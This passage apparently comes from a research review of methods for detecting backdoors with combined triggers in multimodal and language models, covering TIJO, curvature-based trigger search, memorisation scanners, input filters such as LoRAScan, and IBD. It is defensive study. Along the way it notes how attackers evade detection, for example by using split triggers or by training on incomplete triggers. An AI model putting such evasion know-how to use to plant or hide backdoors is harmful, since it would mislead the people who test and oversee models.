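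Shorter prompts are a reasonable compromise. If each prompt includes each candidate with a probability of 5%, it contains about 50 candidates, and a given pair appears in one prompt in 400. After 1,600 prompts, there is a 98% chance that at least one has contained the trigger. Deletion then takes about 50 more runs. Testing each pair separately would take about 300 times as many runs in total, although a trigger that works only half the time would need about twice as many prompts with this method.

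Geneticists have a harder version of this problem because they can't set people's genes. *Learning Predictive Interactions Using Information Gain and Bayesian Network Scoring* (Jiang, Jao and Neapolitan, 2015) presents a method for finding groups of genetic variants that affect disease together. The method scores a pair by its joint information about disease minus the information from each variant alone, the same formula Yang and colleagues later used for synergy. It starts from the strongest single variants and repeatedly adds the variant with the highest interaction score. It stops when the interaction is too small relative to the separate effects, or when adding the variant no longer improves the model.

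On 100 simulated datasets, the method located interacting genetic variants better than nine earlier methods. But a real Alzheimer's dataset had 312,260 variants, or almost 49 billion pairs, so Jiang and colleagues first kept only the 10,000 variants with the largest individual effects. They acknowledge that this step would probably discard pairs of variants that matter only in combination. A tester who screens cues one at a time in records of ordinary use runs the same risk. Randomising the cues would reduce it.

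### Reconstructing the trigger

If the trigger isn't on any list, the tester can try to reconstruct it by searching for a change to clean inputs that makes the model give one particular answer. A tester with access to the weights can guide the search using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.

A combined trigger defeats this search if it changes only one part of the input. If the picture has no patch, changing the question barely affects the target answer, so the search for a trigger word has little to follow. In 2023, Sur, Sikka and colleagues, in *TIJO*, solved this by searching for the word and the visual pattern together. The method works as follows:

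1. Choose one of the model's possible answers as the target.
2. Add a word to every question and a pattern to every picture, then adjust both to make the target answer more likely.
3. Repeat for every possible answer and keep the one for which the search succeeds best.
4. Use how well the search succeeded to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

In step 2, Sur and colleagues add the pattern to the object detector's output, for all 36 objects it reports. They don't use an ordinary image patch because the detector in these models may discard it.

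They tested this on TrojVQA, a collection of more than 800 models that answer questions about pictures, including some with the dual-key backdoors of Walmer and colleagues. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model looks more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Planted trigger | Search for a word | Search for a pattern | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
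| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Single-colour patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and single-colour patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Word and patch, both types | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The single searches work almost perfectly on single triggers but poorly on combined ones. Four earlier methods also reached at most 0.60 on the combined triggers. This is strong evidence that a detector has to vary both cues at once. TIJO does this without a list of candidates or a measure of synergy.

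The method's final classification step needs models already known to be clean or backdoored. The search also finds word-and-pattern combinations that change the answers of clean models, so finding a combination that works doesn't prove that someone planted it. Sur and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.53 on combined triggers when they classified models by how often the reconstructed trigger worked. They found it far more informative to measure how closely the search could fit the target answer.

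Language models have the same problem. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. They assume the tester has the weights but not the training data, and knows what behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. A standard gradient search found plenty of text that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A score based on curvature, which measures how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

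Hughes and colleagues also tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time. The planted trigger usually ranked high, but many other tokens also broke the model's refusals, and in one model the real trigger ranked only in the middle. They report results for single-word triggers and triggers defined by meaning. A combined trigger would be harder to find, because 12,000 tokens form about 72 million pairs and a scan of single tokens would show nothing unusual.

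Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient tester can find by querying the model.

### Text leaked from training

A tester with the weights can also try to make the model repeat the examples that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, found that backdoored models memorise these examples particularly well. Their scanner has four steps:

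1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Look for strings of characters that recur in the results.
3. Score short sequences of tokens from these strings. A suspicious sequence draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and moves it away from the model's normal answer.
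4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that write insecure code when the prompt states a particular year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Most misses occurred because step 2 eliminated the trigger or step 3 ranked it outside the top ten.

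Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on continuous strings rather than separate cues, and it could miss combined triggers for two reasons. First, it examines sequences of two, five or ten tokens, so one cue in the instruction and another later in the message would seldom fit into a single sequence. Second, it works better when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Huang and colleagues trained this tendency out of their models with examples of incomplete triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do the same.

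The first step may still be useful for combined triggers. A leaked training example would contain every cue, so the words that recur in the leaked text could serve as a short list of candidates. Thirty words form 435 pairs, few enough to test them all. This approach is untested, and the leaked text could also include the attacker's examples of incomplete triggers, which would add misleading candidates.

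Hughes and colleagues argue that a tester can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. One reason is that every model has countless harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when asked. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner doesn't need this knowledge, and its first three steps don't. But the fourth step uses one score for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so a different kind of behaviour would need its own score. According to Microsoft, the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and hasn't been tried on models that process images.

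### Blocking inputs that contain the trigger

An operator may not need to know the trigger if a filter can catch it in use. Early filters mostly failed on combined triggers. Huang and colleagues tried three:

- ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. It removed none of the trigger words in instructions and 12.1% of those in messages.
- IMBERT masks words that receive unusually high attention from the model. Activation rates stayed above 95%.
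- STRIP blends the picture with other pictures and checks whether the answer stays the same, as it should if a patch controls the answer. It caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs when set to flag 10% of clean ones.

Huang and colleagues suggest that STRIP failed because the answer also depends heavily on the question. Even a clean model asked about the weather may keep its answer when the extra pictures show no weather. ONION failed because the attacker can choose common words and place them naturally. Removing any one cue is enough to disarm a combined trigger, which in principle should make it easier to disarm than a single word, but ONION removed cues so rarely that it would have disarmed only about one input in eight.

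*LoRAScan*, from 2026, monitors the model's internal activity instead of the text. It protects users who add a small downloaded module, called a LoRA adapter, to a model they trust. The adapter compresses the model's internal signals at many points. *LoRAScan* uses 40 clean prompts to find the 5% of points where activity is most stable, then rejects any prompt that causes large spikes at those points on a few tokens.

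In a test of 75 backdoored adapters, the detector rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. The triggered inputs came equally from five types of attack, one of which used a combined trigger whose parts had to appear in a set order. The paper gives no separate result for this type, but the detector missed about 188 of the 12,475 triggered inputs overall. It therefore caught at least 92% of the 2,495 inputs with combined triggers, even if all the misses were among them.

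That is the best result here for combined triggers in text, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the test compared complete triggers with clean prompts, so it doesn't show whether one trigger word alone would also cause a rejection. A detector that reacts to each word separately would score just as well but would also block harmless prompts. The second weakness is false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, *LoRAScan* would reject about 340 clean prompts for each triggered one. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an adapter has a backdoor, though an operator could collect the rejected prompts and use deletion to look for a cause.

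### The closest method to a synergy detector

*IBD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a backdoor detector that calculates Shapley interactions, not entropy or mutual information, although the paper says it uses information theory. The detector combines half of the features that an image classifier extracts from a picture of one class with half of those from a picture of another. It then measures how much the two halves together raise the score for a class, beyond what each half contributes separately.

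In backdoored models, the attacker's chosen class stood out by its average interaction. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this was between 108 and 213 for the attacker's class, compared with 47 to 50 for the other classes. The proposed explanation is that the poisoned training pictures contain features from every class but are all labelled as the attacker's class, so the model learns to count almost any feature as evidence for that class.

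The version they compared with other detectors is much simpler. It takes ten pictures from each class, adds up the model's raw scores for each answer, and flags any answer with an unusually high total. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, it detected 98% to 100% of the backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs triggers, detected 15% to 33%.

Adding up scores measures whether the model favours one answer on ordinary pictures, not whether cues interact. None of the triggers in the test required two separate cues. A well-trained combined trigger may leave no such bias, as happened with Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B model.

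None of these detectors calculates a partial information decomposition (PID), and the PID studies of multimodal models by Xiu, Fang and their colleagues didn't include backdoored models. TrojVQA would allow a direct test because it contains clean models, models with one trigger and models that need two. Researchers could calculate the synergy between each planted word and patch to see whether synergy can be used to detect a combined trigger when the cues are known. They could then repeat the calculation with candidates that don't include the planted pair, to see whether the method is competitive with TIJO when the cues are unknown.
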